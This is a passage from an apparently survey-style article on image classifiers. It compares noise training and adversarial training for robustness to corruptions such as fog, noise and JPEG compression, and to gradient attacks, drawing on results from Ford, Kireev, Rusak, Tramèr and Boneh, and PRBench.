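The fall from 57% to 10% accuracy on ImageNet, described in the first section, came from saving severely noisy pictures as JPEGs, which barely changes how they look. Ford and colleagues also averaged accuracy over all five severities of Gaussian noise. Noise training raised this average from 40.3% to 67.5% when they added the noise in memory, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the published JPEG files.

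The network could handle noise or compression alone, but not noise followed by compression. In the JPEG test of the same benchmark, which compresses clean pictures, noise training improved accuracy from 56.2% to 63.6%.

We can estimate how unusual this is by assuming that the boundary is flat and that accuracy on every picture falls from 57% in noise of standard deviation σ to 10% after compression. Since Φ⁻¹(0.57) is 0.18 and Φ⁻¹(0.10) is −1.28, compression must have moved the noisy copies 1.46σ towards the errors. A change in a random direction would have to be about one and a half times as long as the noise to have the same effect, and it would be easy to see. The compression artefacts must therefore point towards errors far more than random noise does, although nobody chose them to. JPEG works on small square blocks, so it probably gives the noise a regular structure that was absent from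 the network's training data.

On ImageNet, the accuracy loss that noise training causes in fog is also mostly hidden in the compressed files. With the most severe fog added in memory, noise training lowered accuracy from 51.0% to 39.6%. On the published, compressed files, it lowered accuracy only from 42.9% to 40.3%. The loss looks smaller there because compression reduced the ordinary network's accuracy by eight points and barely changed the noise-trained network's.

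### Attacks that use corruptions

ImageNet-C draws fog patterns at random, but an attacker could choose the most harmful pattern, or choose how an elastic distortion shifts each part of the picture. The set of possible perturbations would stay the same, and only the way of choosing from it would change. Kireev and colleagues describe experiments of this kind by Kang and co-authors (2019), who optimised elastic distortions and JPEG artefacts to make networks fail. Adversarial training in a norm ball could increase robustness to both, but it didn't always help against other perturbations, and some became more harmful.

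Yin and colleagues found single wave patterns that reduce accuracy on ImageNet to below 10% when added to the test images at length 24, while the content stays recognisable. An attacker could use such a pattern without computing anything for the particular image.

A network that withstands attacks but fails in fog might therefore fail because it trained on the wrong perturbation set, and not because random and worst-case robustness are different. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, show that perturbation sets can conflict even when an attacker chooses from both. They use an artificial task with two labels, +1 and −1, and two kinds of evidence:

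- One strong number equals the correct label with probability p, and otherwise equals the opposite label.
- Each of d weak numbers is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and its mean is η times the label, where η is small.

With p = 95%, d = 10,000 and η = 0.02, a classifier that uses only the strong number is right 95% of the time. One that adds up the weak numbers is right 97.7% of the time, because their sum has a mean of ±200 and a standard deviation of 100. The two attacks to compare are an ℓ∞ attack, which can change each number by up to 0.04, and an ℓ1 attack, which can make changes whose absolute sizes add up to at most 2.

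| Classifier | No attack | Every number by up to 0.04 | Total change up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong number only | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sum of weak numbers | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

No classifier can avoid this problem. The ℓ∞ attack can shift the weak numbers of a +1 case to look like those of a −1 case, without changing the strong number. The ℓ1 attack can flip the strong number of a −1 case without changing the weak ones. The two altered cases then have exactly the same distribution, so any label that is right for one is wrong for the other. The error rates under the two attacks must therefore average at least one half, which is no better than always giving the same label. Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar but slightly weaker result for ℓ∞ attacks combined with small rotations and shifts.

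The conflict is much milder on real images. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on several kinds of attack at once, using the most harmful one for each image. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this usually raised the error on each attack by 5 to 10 percentage points, compared with a network trained on that attack alone. An MNIST network trained on three kinds of norm ball did much worse, with 52% accuracy against attacks that don't use gradients. They also note that their artificial task is far simpler than real data and doesn't prove that the conflict is unavoidable in practice.

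They also found that an attacker who combines a small ℓ∞ perturbation with a small rotation can defeat networks that withstand either one alone. Ford and colleagues' network had the same weakness to noise followed by compression, even without an attacker.

### Similarity between training and test corruptions

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) study whether the similarity between training and test images explains which corruptions a training method protects against. They describe each transformation by the average change it causes in a network's last hidden layer. For each training method, they draw 100,000 of its random transformations and find the one whose effect is closest to the average effect of a test corruption.

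They applied this measure to 512 training methods, made from all combinations of nine basic transformations such as shifts, rotations and colour changes. For twelve of the fifteen corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, training methods that came closer to the corruption generally had lower error on it (a rank correlation above 0.6). For example, a picture overlaid with shifted copies of itself resembles one with motion blur, and training on such pictures reduced errors on motion blur even though no training image contained it. The measure worked poorly for brightness.

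Mintun and colleagues then built the set of ten dissimilar corruptions mentioned in the first section, which are about as hard for an ordinary network as those in ImageNet-C. One training method they tested adds Gaussian noise to square patches of the images. On ImageNet-C, this method had an error rate of 49.3%, against 58.1% for ordinary training. On the new corruptions, the rates were 56.6% and 57.7%, so its advantage fell from 8.8 points to 1.1.

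Similarity may also explain why training on fog noise did not prepare models for fog. Fog noise matches fog in the strength of each frequency, but that is only one kind of similarity, and Mintun and colleagues treat frequency as a separate influence from the similarity they measure.

However, most of the training images don't have to be similar to the test images. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, errors on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. Broader training methods also kept more of their advantage on the new corruptions. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix, which both alter images in many different ways, gave an error rate of 48.3% on these corruptions, still 9.4 points lower than ordinary training.

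## Does adversarial training help on corrupted images?

Adversarial training helps on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, especially if the training radius is much smaller than the one used to defend against attacks. On ImageNet, the best radius found in a careful search improved results by about one percentage point, while networks trained to withstand attacks lost about ten points. These experiments date from 2019 to 2021, and the researchers drew opposite conclusions from them.

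### Gains on CIFAR-10 and losses on ImageNet

Ford and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on ℓ∞ attacks of radius 8/255. It averaged 80.9% accuracy over fifteen corruptions, against 76.3% for an ordinary network. (Their fifteen leave out Gaussian noise and frost and include two of the extra corruptions, speckle noise and Gaussian blur.)

Most of this gain is on noisy images. On the three kinds of noise, the ordinary network averaged 58.5% and the adversarially trained one 77.8%. On the other twelve corruptions, they averaged 80.7% and 81.8%. That one-point difference depends on glass blur, where accuracy rose from 51.1% to 80.2%. On the remaining eleven, the adversarially trained network is about 1.5 points worse on average, because its losses in fog and at low contrast outweigh its gains on pixelated and compressed pictures.

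Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found large losses on ImageNet-C. They took two public networks that other researchers had trained to withstand ℓ∞ attacks and compared them with ordinary networks of the same size:

| Corruption | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, adversarial | ResNet-152, ordinary | ResNet-152, adversarial |
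|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fifteen | 39.2% | 29.1% | 45.0% | 35.0% |
| The twelve other than noise | 42.3% | 32.0% | 47.9% | 35.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 29.3% | 20.5% | 35.7% | 35.2% |
| Defocus blur | 38.7% | 21.4% | 45.1% | 22.1% |
| Glass blur | 26.8% | 30.8% | 32.8% | 31.7% |
| Snow | 32.5% | 24.4% | 38.7% | 42.0% |
| Pixelation | 44.8% | 53.4% | 50.5% | 54.1% |
| JPEG compression | 53.4% | 56.3% | 60.5% | 58.0% |

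Pixelation is the only corruption on which both adversarially trained networks did better. The ResNet-152 comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the adversarially trained version also had an extra layer for removing noise.

The results on Gaussian noise don't fit the geometric argument well. If adversarial training moves errors further from the image, it should also reduce errors in noise, but one network got worse and the other didn't improve. Rusak and colleagues used the published JPEG files, whose compression altered the noise, so this is an imperfect test of the argument. But compression can't be the whole explanation, because their noise-trained ResNet-50s classified between 58% and 67% of the same files correctly.

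They also tested an AlexNet trained on universal perturbations, which are single changes that cause errors when added to many different images. This training raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 21.1% to 22.2%, but the whole gain came from the noise corruptions. On the other twelve corruptions, accuracy fell from 23.9% to 23.1%.

### The choice of corruptions

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent. They trained ResNet-18 networks to sort ImageNet photographs into birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish. Their attacks ranged in strength from about 1/255 to 13/255. Their robustness score divides a network's accuracy on perturbed images by its accuracy on clean ones, so lower overall accuracy doesn't by itself reduce the score.

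They built their own set of ten perturbations because ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur but no rotations, translations or hidden objects. They found that training on one kind of noise also protects a network against the others. For example, an ordinary network kept 79% of its clean accuracy under salt-and-pepper noise, while a network trained on Gaussian noise kept 98%. The same was true of blurs, so they included only one noise and one blur. They also left out JPEG compression because it barely affected the ordinary network.

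These choices matter because adversarial training helps most on noise. In Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, the average gain is 19.3 points on noise and 1.0 on the other corruptions. Noise makes up three of their fifteen corruptions. If noise made up one in ten, the overall gain would fall from 4.7 points to 2.8.

"Independent" is also a strong word to use just because an average doesn't change. If adversarial training raises a network's accuracy on noise and lowers it by the same amount in fog, the average stays the same, but the training has clearly affected both.

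Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020) reached a more negative conclusion in *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*. They adjusted the strength of an attack and of six natural perturbations until each lowered an ordinary ResNet-152's accuracy by ten percentage points. The natural perturbations were elastic distortion, occlusion, Gaussian noise, wave distortion, reduced colour saturation and Gaussian blur. They then trained networks on attacks of that strength, using CIFAR-10 and four other image datasets, including one of bird species and one of car models.

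In the experiment by Gulshad and colleagues, adversarial training made the drop in accuracy on naturally perturbed images larger, and in some cases, such as partly hidden birds, doubled it. They report that in an earlier experiment by Laugros and colleagues, adversarial training made no difference to performance on natural perturbations. Gulshad and colleagues attribute the disagreement to having matched the strengths of the perturbations in their own experiment. That could explain why the sizes of the effects differ, but the two experiments also used different images, networks and perturbations.

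### Lost clean accuracy

An adversarially trained network usually starts with lower accuracy on clean images, and corruption then reduces it further. Rusak and colleagues describe clean accuracy as a kind of upper bound on accuracy under corruption. Dividing the second by the first, as Laugros and colleagues do, separates the two effects:

| Test and network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under corruption | Share kept |
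|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, ordinary | 95% | 76.3% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10-C, adversarial, 8/255 | 87.3% | 80.9% | 93% |
| ImageNet-C, ordinary ResNet-50 | 75.2% | 39.2% | 52% |
| ImageNet-C, adversarial ResNet-50 | 60.5% | 29.1% | 48% |

On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network is about eight points less accurate than the ordinary one on clean images, but it loses so little accuracy under corruption that it scores higher on corrupted images. On ImageNet, it is almost fifteen points less accurate on clean images and still trails on corrupted ones. If the adversarially trained ResNet-50 had kept the same share of its clean accuracy as the ordinary one, it would have scored about 31.5% on ImageNet-C. By this estimate, its lower clean accuracy accounts for nearly eight of the ten points separating the two networks on ImageNet-C.

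Fog and contrast account for the rest. On the other thirteen corruptions, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 keeps an average of 54% of its clean accuracy and the ordinary one keeps 51%. The adversarially trained network keeps a larger share than the ordinary one on only five of them (glass blur, zoom blur, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression) and a smaller share on the other eight.

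### The training radius

Adversarial training can help or hurt accuracy on corrupted images, depending on the training radius. A smaller radius reduces accuracy on clean images less. Kireev and colleagues pointed out that earlier researchers had tested public networks without adjusting the radius, which developers had chosen for robustness to attack. They instead trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at a range of radii. When they trained with ℓ∞ attacks, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 82.7% at radius 1/255 and 73.8% at the usual 8/255, compared with about 74.6% for ordinary training.

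Euclidean attacks gave a similar curve:

| Training radius | 0 (ordinary) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C | 74.6% | 78.2% | 81.9% | 83.4% | 82.9% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

A training radius of 0.1 gives the best average accuracy on corrupted images, with accuracy on clean images still at 93.6%. The best radius depends on the corruption, from 0.05 for frost to 0.5 for impulse noise. Attacks are usually tested at a radius of 0.5, so a network meant for corrupted images should be trained differently from one meant to withstand attacks. Increasing the training radius helps with both up to a point, but after that it lowers average accuracy on corrupted images.

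Kireev and colleagues chose the best radius using scores on the test corruptions, which could exaggerate the method's benefit. They repeated the choice using only the benchmark's four extra corruptions and got the same radii on CIFAR-10. A wider network's score also rose, from 75.6% with ordinary training to 84.8% with ℓ∞ training at its best radius, so the gain isn't limited to ResNet-18.

The radius doesn't explain every difference on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, the network Ford and colleagues tested gained 4.6 points on average, while the one Kireev and colleagues trained lost a little. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to the network design and training settings. The two averages also cover slightly different corruptions.

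#### A much smaller gain on ImageNet

Searching over perturbation radii takes a lot of compute on ImageNet, so Kireev and colleagues used ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth class. Ordinary training gave 47.5% accuracy on corrupted images. The best network adversarially trained with ℓ∞ perturbations reached 47.7%, and the best one trained with Euclidean perturbations reached 48.4%. Neither lost more than 0.3 points of accuracy on clean images.

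The 0.9-point gain comes from severe corruption. At the mildest severity, the Euclidean network was slightly worse than the ordinary one (70.1% against 70.9%), and at the highest severity it was 2.5 points better (27.9% against 25.4%). A gain this small could be partly due to chance. Kireev and his co-authors repeated only one of their methods on CIFAR-10 with different random starting weights, and its scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

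Choosing a small radius therefore avoids the large losses on ImageNet but doesn't reproduce the large gain on CIFAR-10. Kireev and colleagues don't explain why the gain is so much smaller.

The results of Gulshad and colleagues also don't fit a simple explanation based on the radius. An attack at 8/255 makes an ordinary CIFAR-10 network misclassify nearly every image, so an attack that lowers its accuracy by only ten points must be far weaker. Yet training on these weak attacks still lowered accuracy on natural perturbations. Gulshad and colleagues started from networks already trained on ImageNet and used different perturbations, but nobody has shown that either difference is responsible.

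#### Mixing clean and attacked images

Another way to protect clean accuracy is to include clean images in adversarial training. AdvProp, a method by Xie and co-authors, does this and also uses separate sets of normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers inside a network, for clean and attacked images. After training, the network uses only the set for clean images.

In Kireev and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, AdvProp had 94.7% clean accuracy and 82.9% accuracy under corruption. Plain ℓ∞ training at its best radius had 93.3% and 82.7%. AdvProp recovered most of the clean accuracy that plain ℓ∞ training loses, but barely improved accuracy under corruption. Mixing clean and attacked images without AdvProp's separate layers brought no benefit.

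Small radii also make adversarial training faster, because an attack with a single gradient step is strong enough. On CIFAR-10, this training took 1.3 hours on one GPU, compared with 0.8 hours for ordinary training.

### Confidence on corrupted images

A network that is often wrong under corruption is less dangerous if its confidence also falls. The expected calibration error measures how closely confidence matches accuracy. It is computed by grouping predictions by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, so a perfect score is zero.

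On CIFAR-10-C, Kireev and colleagues measured an error of 16.6% for the ordinary network and 10.5% for the best network adversarially trained with Euclidean perturbations. On clean images, adversarial training raised the error slightly, from 2.9% to 3.7%. On ImageNet-100-C, Euclidean training lowered the error from 10.0% to 9.4%, but ℓ∞ training raised it to 12.4%.

On CIFAR-10-C, calibration tended to keep improving at larger radii even after accuracy had started to fall. Better calibration isn't necessarily a benefit, though. On a test set with ten equally common labels, a network that gave every label a probability of 10% would be perfectly calibrated but no more accurate than random guessing.

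### Comparison with noise training

Kireev and colleagues set out to explain why adversarial training does better than noise training on corrupted images. In their first comparison, adversarial training reached 83.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, and noise training reached 80.5%. The noise-trained network learned only from images with Gaussian noise at a fixed standard deviation of 0.05.

#### Overfitting to one noise level

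With noise of that strength, nearly all noisy copies of an image are about 2.77 away from it, close to the surface of a sphere around it. Noise training lowers the average loss on that surface but doesn't directly control the loss inside. Adversarial training is designed to lower the largest loss anywhere in its ball, which includes the clean image at the centre.

Kireev and colleagues added noise of various strengths to 1,000 test images. The noise-trained network had its lowest loss when the noise had a standard deviation just below 0.05. Its loss was higher for stronger noise, as expected, but also for weaker noise and for clean images. The network had specialised in one amount of noise, a problem the adversarially trained network didn't have.

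A simple repair is to add noise to only half the images in each batch. With this change and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, accuracy rose from 92.5% to 93.2% on clean images and from 80.5% to 85.0% on CIFAR-10-C, where adversarial training reached 83.4%. Ford and his co-authors had compromised by drawing a different noise level for each image.

The problem was worse on ImageNet-100. When every training image contained noise, even the weakest noise tried (standard deviation 0.001) lowered accuracy on corrupted images from 47.5% to 46.7%. Adding noise to only half the images raised that accuracy to 55.2% but lowered clean accuracy from 86.6% to 83.8%. It also only partly fixed the problem, since the loss at a noise level of 0.2 was still about 1.6 times the loss at 0.45.

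#### Which method is better?

The claim that adversarial training is better doesn't survive this repair. There is a fair objection to the comparison, which Kireev and colleagues raise themselves: Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions, and training on it also helps with the other two kinds of noise. Splitting their CIFAR-10-C results by type deals with most of this objection:

| Training | Three kinds of noise | Other twelve corruptions | All fifteen |
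|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.9% | 80.1% | 74.6% |
| Noise on every image | 84.6% | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| Noise on half the images | 89.8% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| Adversarial, radius 0.1 | 81.6% | 83.8% | 83.4% |

On the twelve corruptions other than noise, adversarial training and the repaired version of noise training perform equally well. Before the repair, noise training did slightly worse than ordinary training on these corruptions, so most of adversarial training's apparent advantage there came from comparing it with a badly designed version of noise training.

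On ImageNet, noise training looks better than adversarial training for corrupted images. Rusak and colleagues continued training an ordinary ResNet-50, adding strong Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.5) to half the images. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. Excluding noise corruptions, it rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, and clean accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. On ImageNet-100, adversarial training in a norm ball gained at most 0.9 points in total, and a variant based on perceptual distance gained 1.3. The two experiments used different classes and networks, but the gap is large.

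They also found that mixing five noise levels scored 45.2% on corruptions other than noise, which was worse than using the single level. So training with a single noise level isn't harmful as long as the network also sees clean images.

Adversarial training still has the practical advantage of needing no examples of the test corruptions. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, it worked about equally well whether attacked images made up all or half of each batch.

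#### Why the two methods have similar effects

For very small perturbations, both methods have a similar effect on the loss. If the loss is nearly linear around an image, then

largest loss within distance ε ≈ loss on the clean image + ε × length of the gradient

Lowering the left side therefore also shortens the gradient, so the loss changes less when the image changes. Training with small amounts of noise has a related effect, for which Kireev and colleagues cite a 1995 result by Bishop. If this were the whole explanation, penalising long gradients directly could replace both noise and attacks.

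On CIFAR-10-C, the gradient penalty reached about 78% accuracy, better than ordinary training but well below the 83.4% and 85.0% of the other two methods. Both methods must therefore do more than flatten the loss very close to the image. This is plausible for noise training, since its perturbations are up to 55 times as long as those of adversarial training at radius 0.1.

#### An attacker limited to noise

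Rusak and colleagues also combined the two methods. In their adversarial noise training, a second network learns the noise distribution that most raises the classifier's loss. The noise must be independent at each pixel and have a fixed length, about the same as Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5. The two networks train in turn, so the noise changes as the classifier adapts.

This raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C to 51.1%, or 47.7% without the noise corruptions, compared with 49.4% and 47.1% for Gaussian noise. Accuracy on clean images stayed at 76.0%. Letting the generator produce small patches of related pixels raised accuracy on snowy images from 36% to 39%, probably because the patches look a little like snowflakes.

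The generator counts as an attacker under the shared formula because it chooses a distribution to harm a particular model, although it can't design a perturbation for each image. Its success suggests that searching for harmful perturbations doesn't in itself damage accuracy on ImageNet-C. The damage depends on which perturbations the search can choose from and how much clean accuracy the training gives up.

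### The check on failed defences

Ford and colleagues, as noted above, found that none of the failed ImageNet defences they tested improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Testing accuracy in noise is a useful check on a defence because it doesn't use gradients. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to one of eight levels. A tiny change to a value usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The attack fails and the network looks robust, although the nearest misclassified images are as close as before. The zero gradient doesn't affect accuracy in noise, and measuring that accuracy takes much less computation than running a strong attack.

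A poor result is only a warning, because some real defences also fail the check. Examples are the thresholding MNIST network described earlier and the adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Rusak and colleagues tested. Under a very weak ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.001, the ResNet-50 had 58.5% accuracy and an ordinary network had 18.1%. But in Gaussian noise, the ResNet-50 had 20.5% accuracy and the ordinary network had 29.3%. The ResNet-50's lower clean accuracy doesn't fully explain this, because it kept 34% of that accuracy in noise, while the ordinary network kept 39% of its own.

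A good result doesn't prove that a defence works either. Noise training passes the check easily, but in experiments by Robey and colleagues, the network trained on uniform noise had about 1% accuracy under PGD. Adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network to give similar scores to a clean image and its attacked version, is another example. Hendrycks and Dietterich reported that it improved robustness to corruption on a smaller version of ImageNet, but Rusak and colleagues note that later researchers found it didn't improve adversarial robustness.

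All the defences in the original check were known failures, so we can't learn from the experiment how often the check would reject a defence that works. Failing the check is a reason to look for a stronger attack, and only that attack can show whether the defence is broken.

### Larger networks

The older results may not carry over to current networks. The ResNet-50 that did badly on ImageNet-C had 60.5% clean accuracy, almost fifteen points below an ordinary one. By May 2026, the leading adversarially trained ImageNet network on RobustBench had 78.62%, and Bunzel found that such networks lose an average of 8.5 points of clean accuracy. Since lost clean accuracy explains most of the older loss under corruption, we should expect newer networks to lose less accuracy on corrupted images. Testing this prediction would require running them on ImageNet-C alongside ordinary networks of the same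 design.

The prediction is weaker for vision-language models. Their vision encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers for the language model, usually learns from a huge collection of captioned images before any adversarial training. None of the experiments above tested such an encoder, and its starting robustness may be very different from a ResNet's. DINOv3, the large network from the first section, is about twice as accurate on ImageNet-C as a standard ResNet-50. A one-point gain on a ResNet-18 is weak evidence of what adversarial training would do to such a network.

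## Does training on corrupted images help against attacks?

Training on noise makes a network somewhat more accurate under extremely small attacks, but its accuracy under attacks of the usual size stays close to zero. Although Ford and colleagues found that noise training moves the nearest errors further from the image, it doesn't move them nearly far enough to prevent these larger attacks from succeeding.

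### Noise chosen to do harm

Rusak and colleagues attacked two of their ResNet-50 networks, one trained on Gaussian noise and the other on noise that a small generator network had learned to make as harmful as possible.

The generator never receives the image, so it can't target particular pixels in it. It can only change how the noise values are distributed, for example by making a few of them extreme.

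Even choosing only the noise distribution makes noise much more harmful. The researchers increased the strength of the noise on each test image until an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified it. The median Euclidean length of the noise at that point was 39.0 for Gaussian noise and 16.2 for learned noise. An attack designed for each image lowered the same kind of network's accuracy from 75.2% to 41.1% with perturbations no longer than about 0.12, less than a hundredth of the median for learned noise.

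During training, 50% of the images in each batch are clean, 30% carry noise from the current generator, and 20% carry noise from earlier versions of it. The earlier noise keeps the classifier from forgetting what it has learned. Without it, accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 51.1% to 48.9%. The researchers also start a new generator about three times per pass through the training images.

The search may matter less for robustness to corruptions than the variety of noise it produces. The generator has only 983 weights, and training with a 12-weight version still gave 49.5% accuracy on ImageNet-C. When Rusak and colleagues trained a classifier on random draws from the learned noise distributions, it matched the full method's 51.1%. On the corruptions other than noise, it reached 47.3%, against 47.7% for the full method.

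### Very small attacks

The researchers attacked the networks with PGD in an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.001 and with another gradient attack in a Euclidean ball of radius 0.12. Each attack used 200 steps. The second column below gives the median length of Gaussian noise that causes an error.

| Training | Gaussian noise needed | ImageNet-C | Clean images in the attack test | Euclidean attack, 0.12 | ℓ∞ attack, 0.001 |
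|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.0 | 39.2% | 75.2% | 41.1% | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 74.8 | 49.4% | 75.3% | 49.0% | 28.1% |
| Learned noise | 136.7 | 51.1% | 75.7% | 50.1% | 28.6% |
| Adversarial | not reported | 29.1% | 60.5% | 58.1% | 58.5% |

Both kinds of noise training raised accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack by about ten points without lowering clean accuracy. Adversarial training raised accuracy under the attack by 40 points. The attack reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy by only two points from its clean accuracy of 60.5%, while the network trained on Gaussian noise lost 47 points from its clean accuracy of 75.3%.

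The results for the two noise-trained networks count against the idea that robustness to noise and robustness to attack rise together. The network trained on learned noise tolerates Gaussian noise of 1.8 times the magnitude that the network trained on Gaussian noise tolerates. If the distance to the nearest error had grown in the same proportion, the attack results should have improved clearly. They improved by only 1.1 points under the Euclidean attack and 0.5 under the ℓ∞ attack.

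These attacks are also tiny. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one of the 255 colour steps in a typical image file, so saving the attacked picture in such a file would round the change away. The usual ImageNet radius, 4/255, is almost 16 times larger. Rusak and colleagues say they only wanted to check that noise training hadn't made the network easier to attack. Their test is suitable for that, but it can't show that the network would withstand an attack carried out with an ordinary image file.

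The gain was larger on MNIST. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, accuracy was 55.8% for the ordinary network, 73.6% for the one trained on Gaussian noise and 76.3% for the one trained on learned noise. But 0.1 is again a small radius, since researchers usually allow changes of 0.3 on MNIST. At 0.3, Robey and colleagues measured accuracy under PGD of 0.01% for an ordinary network, 5.23% for one trained on uniform noise and 94.45% for one trained adversarially. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, noise training slightly lowered accuracy under attack, from 2.72% to 2.08%.

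### Attacks at the usual radius

The broadest comparison is PRBench, which Zhang and colleagues released in November 2025. It covers 229 trained models, seven datasets and ten network designs. PRBench compares ordinary training, six versions of adversarial training, methods that train on random perturbations, and a hybrid of the last two.

The random perturbations in training come from a uniform, Gaussian or Laplace distribution. A Laplace distribution has more very small and very large values than a Gaussian one. Another method, which uses conditional value at risk, draws 20 random perturbations of each image and concentrates on those with the highest loss.

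The following results are for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The networks trained on perturbations used an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | C&W, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.01% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.28% | 0.05% | 0.02% | 0.0% |
| Conditional value at risk | 89.91% | 41.79% | 33.45% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
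| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.83% | 50.86% | 49.46% | 49.18% | 46.34% |

Training on noise gives the network no measurable adversarial robustness at this radius. Zhang and colleagues report near-zero accuracy under strong attacks for every method that relies on random perturbations, across their datasets and network designs.

#### Why 41.79% became zero

The network trained with conditional value at risk appears fairly robust under PGD, but it classifies no images correctly under the C&W attack, named after Carlini and Wagner. Both attacks take 20 steps in the relevant comparison. PGD changes the image to raise the loss, while C&W changes it to raise a wrong label's score above the right label's. The network had the same weights in both tests, so every image it classified correctly under PGD had a harmful perturbation that PGD didn't find.

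A network's loss can be nearly flat around an image, or slope in unhelpful directions, even when errors are close by. An attack that follows the loss then gets stuck, while one that follows the label scores may not. The PGD results already suggested this problem, because doubling the number of steps lowered this network's accuracy by eight points and the adversarially trained network's by only 1.4. VGG-19, an older network design, showed the same problem, with 34.88% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD but 0.02% under C&W.

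The PGD score also varied greatly between implementations. Robey and colleagues, who proposed the method, measured 0.71% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, while the version Zhang and colleagues trained scored 41.79%. Neither result is evidence of real robustness. On MNIST, Robey and colleagues reported 26.03% for their method at radius 0.3, far above ordinary training. They tested only with PGD, so accuracy could also drop under a different attack.

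### Is probabilistic robustness free?

Zhang and colleagues claim that adversarial training also gives probabilistic robustness "for free". For their main measure, they take the clean test images that a network classifies correctly, apply 100 random perturbations to each and average the share that leave the answer correct. At radius 0.03, the average is 99.63% for the adversarially trained ResNet-18, 99.12% for the one trained on uniform noise and 97.64% for the ordinary one. At radius 0.1, the figures are 96.59%, 82.32% and 61.65%.

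The measure leaves out every image whose clean version the network gets wrong. This favours adversarial training, because adversarially trained networks get about 16% of clean images wrong, compared with 6% for noise-trained networks. A user who wants correct answers on noisy images has to count those failures too.

Multiplying the measure by clean accuracy gives an estimate of accuracy over all images. The estimate is rough because it ignores images that a network gets wrong when clean but right after noise is added. The table gives this estimate for uniform noise at four radii, for ResNet-18 and for ViT-L, a much larger network discussed below.

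| Network and training | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.12 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 93% | 72% | 58% | 45% | 0% |
| ResNet-18, uniform noise | 93% | 86% | 78% | 66% | 0% |
| ResNet-18, Gaussian noise | 93% | 90% | 86% | 80% | not reported |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 84% | 82% | 81% | 80% | 46% |
| ViT-L, ordinary | 98% | 94% | 91% | 87% | 0% |
| ViT-L, uniform noise | 98% | 95% | 93% | 89% | 0% |
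| ViT-L, adversarial | 87% | 87% | 86% | 86% | 43% |

At radius 0.03, adversarial training makes ResNet-18 about nine points less accurate on noisy images than ordinary training does. The ordinary network is already stable under noise this weak, so the extra stability can't make up for the lost clean accuracy. At 0.1, adversarial training overtakes uniform-noise training, with about 81% accuracy compared to 78%, but this noise is three times as strong as the noise used to train the uniform-noise network. The network trained on Gaussian noise is still more accurate than the adversarially trained one at 0.1, and the two are about equal at 0.12.

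Adversarial training holds up better as the noise gets stronger. All these networks do worse at the same nominal radius when the test noise is Gaussian instead of uniform. At a radius of 0.12, the same arithmetic then gives about 77% for adversarial training and 66% for Gaussian-noise training.

The size of the trade-off also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels, uniform-noise training leads about 73% to 58% at radius 0.03 but trails 30% to 52% at 0.12. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 labels and smaller images than ImageNet, it leads at all four radii, from 64% to 50% at the smallest to 49% to 46% at the largest.

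#### Which images should count?

Zhang and colleagues count only images that the network classifies correctly when clean, arguing that it shouldn't get credit for keeping a wrong answer. They say the code by Robey and colleagues mistakenly included images that were misclassified when clean, and they removed those images from the calculation.

But the formula of Robey and colleagues counts an image as a success only if at least a chosen share of its perturbed copies get the correct label, so an image that always gets the same wrong label is a failure. Zhang and colleagues also quote other researchers who hold that a misclassified image should have a robustness of zero. That is an argument for keeping the image in the average, which makes the average lower than if the image were removed.

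Counting only correctly classified images, instead of all test images, reverses the ranking of the two methods. In the experiments by Robey and colleagues, at least 99% of random perturbations did no harm on 88.55% of all test images for conditional value at risk and 82.32% for adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues counted only correctly classified images and found 92.56% for conditional value at risk and 98.01% for adversarial training. Multiplying their figures by clean accuracy converts them to shares of all test images, about 83% and 82%, which puts adversarial training slightly behind.

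A measure that covers only correctly classified images is still useful for separating a network's stability under noise from its clean accuracy, much as dividing corruption accuracy by clean accuracy does. It causes problems when someone uses it to decide which network will give more correct answers.

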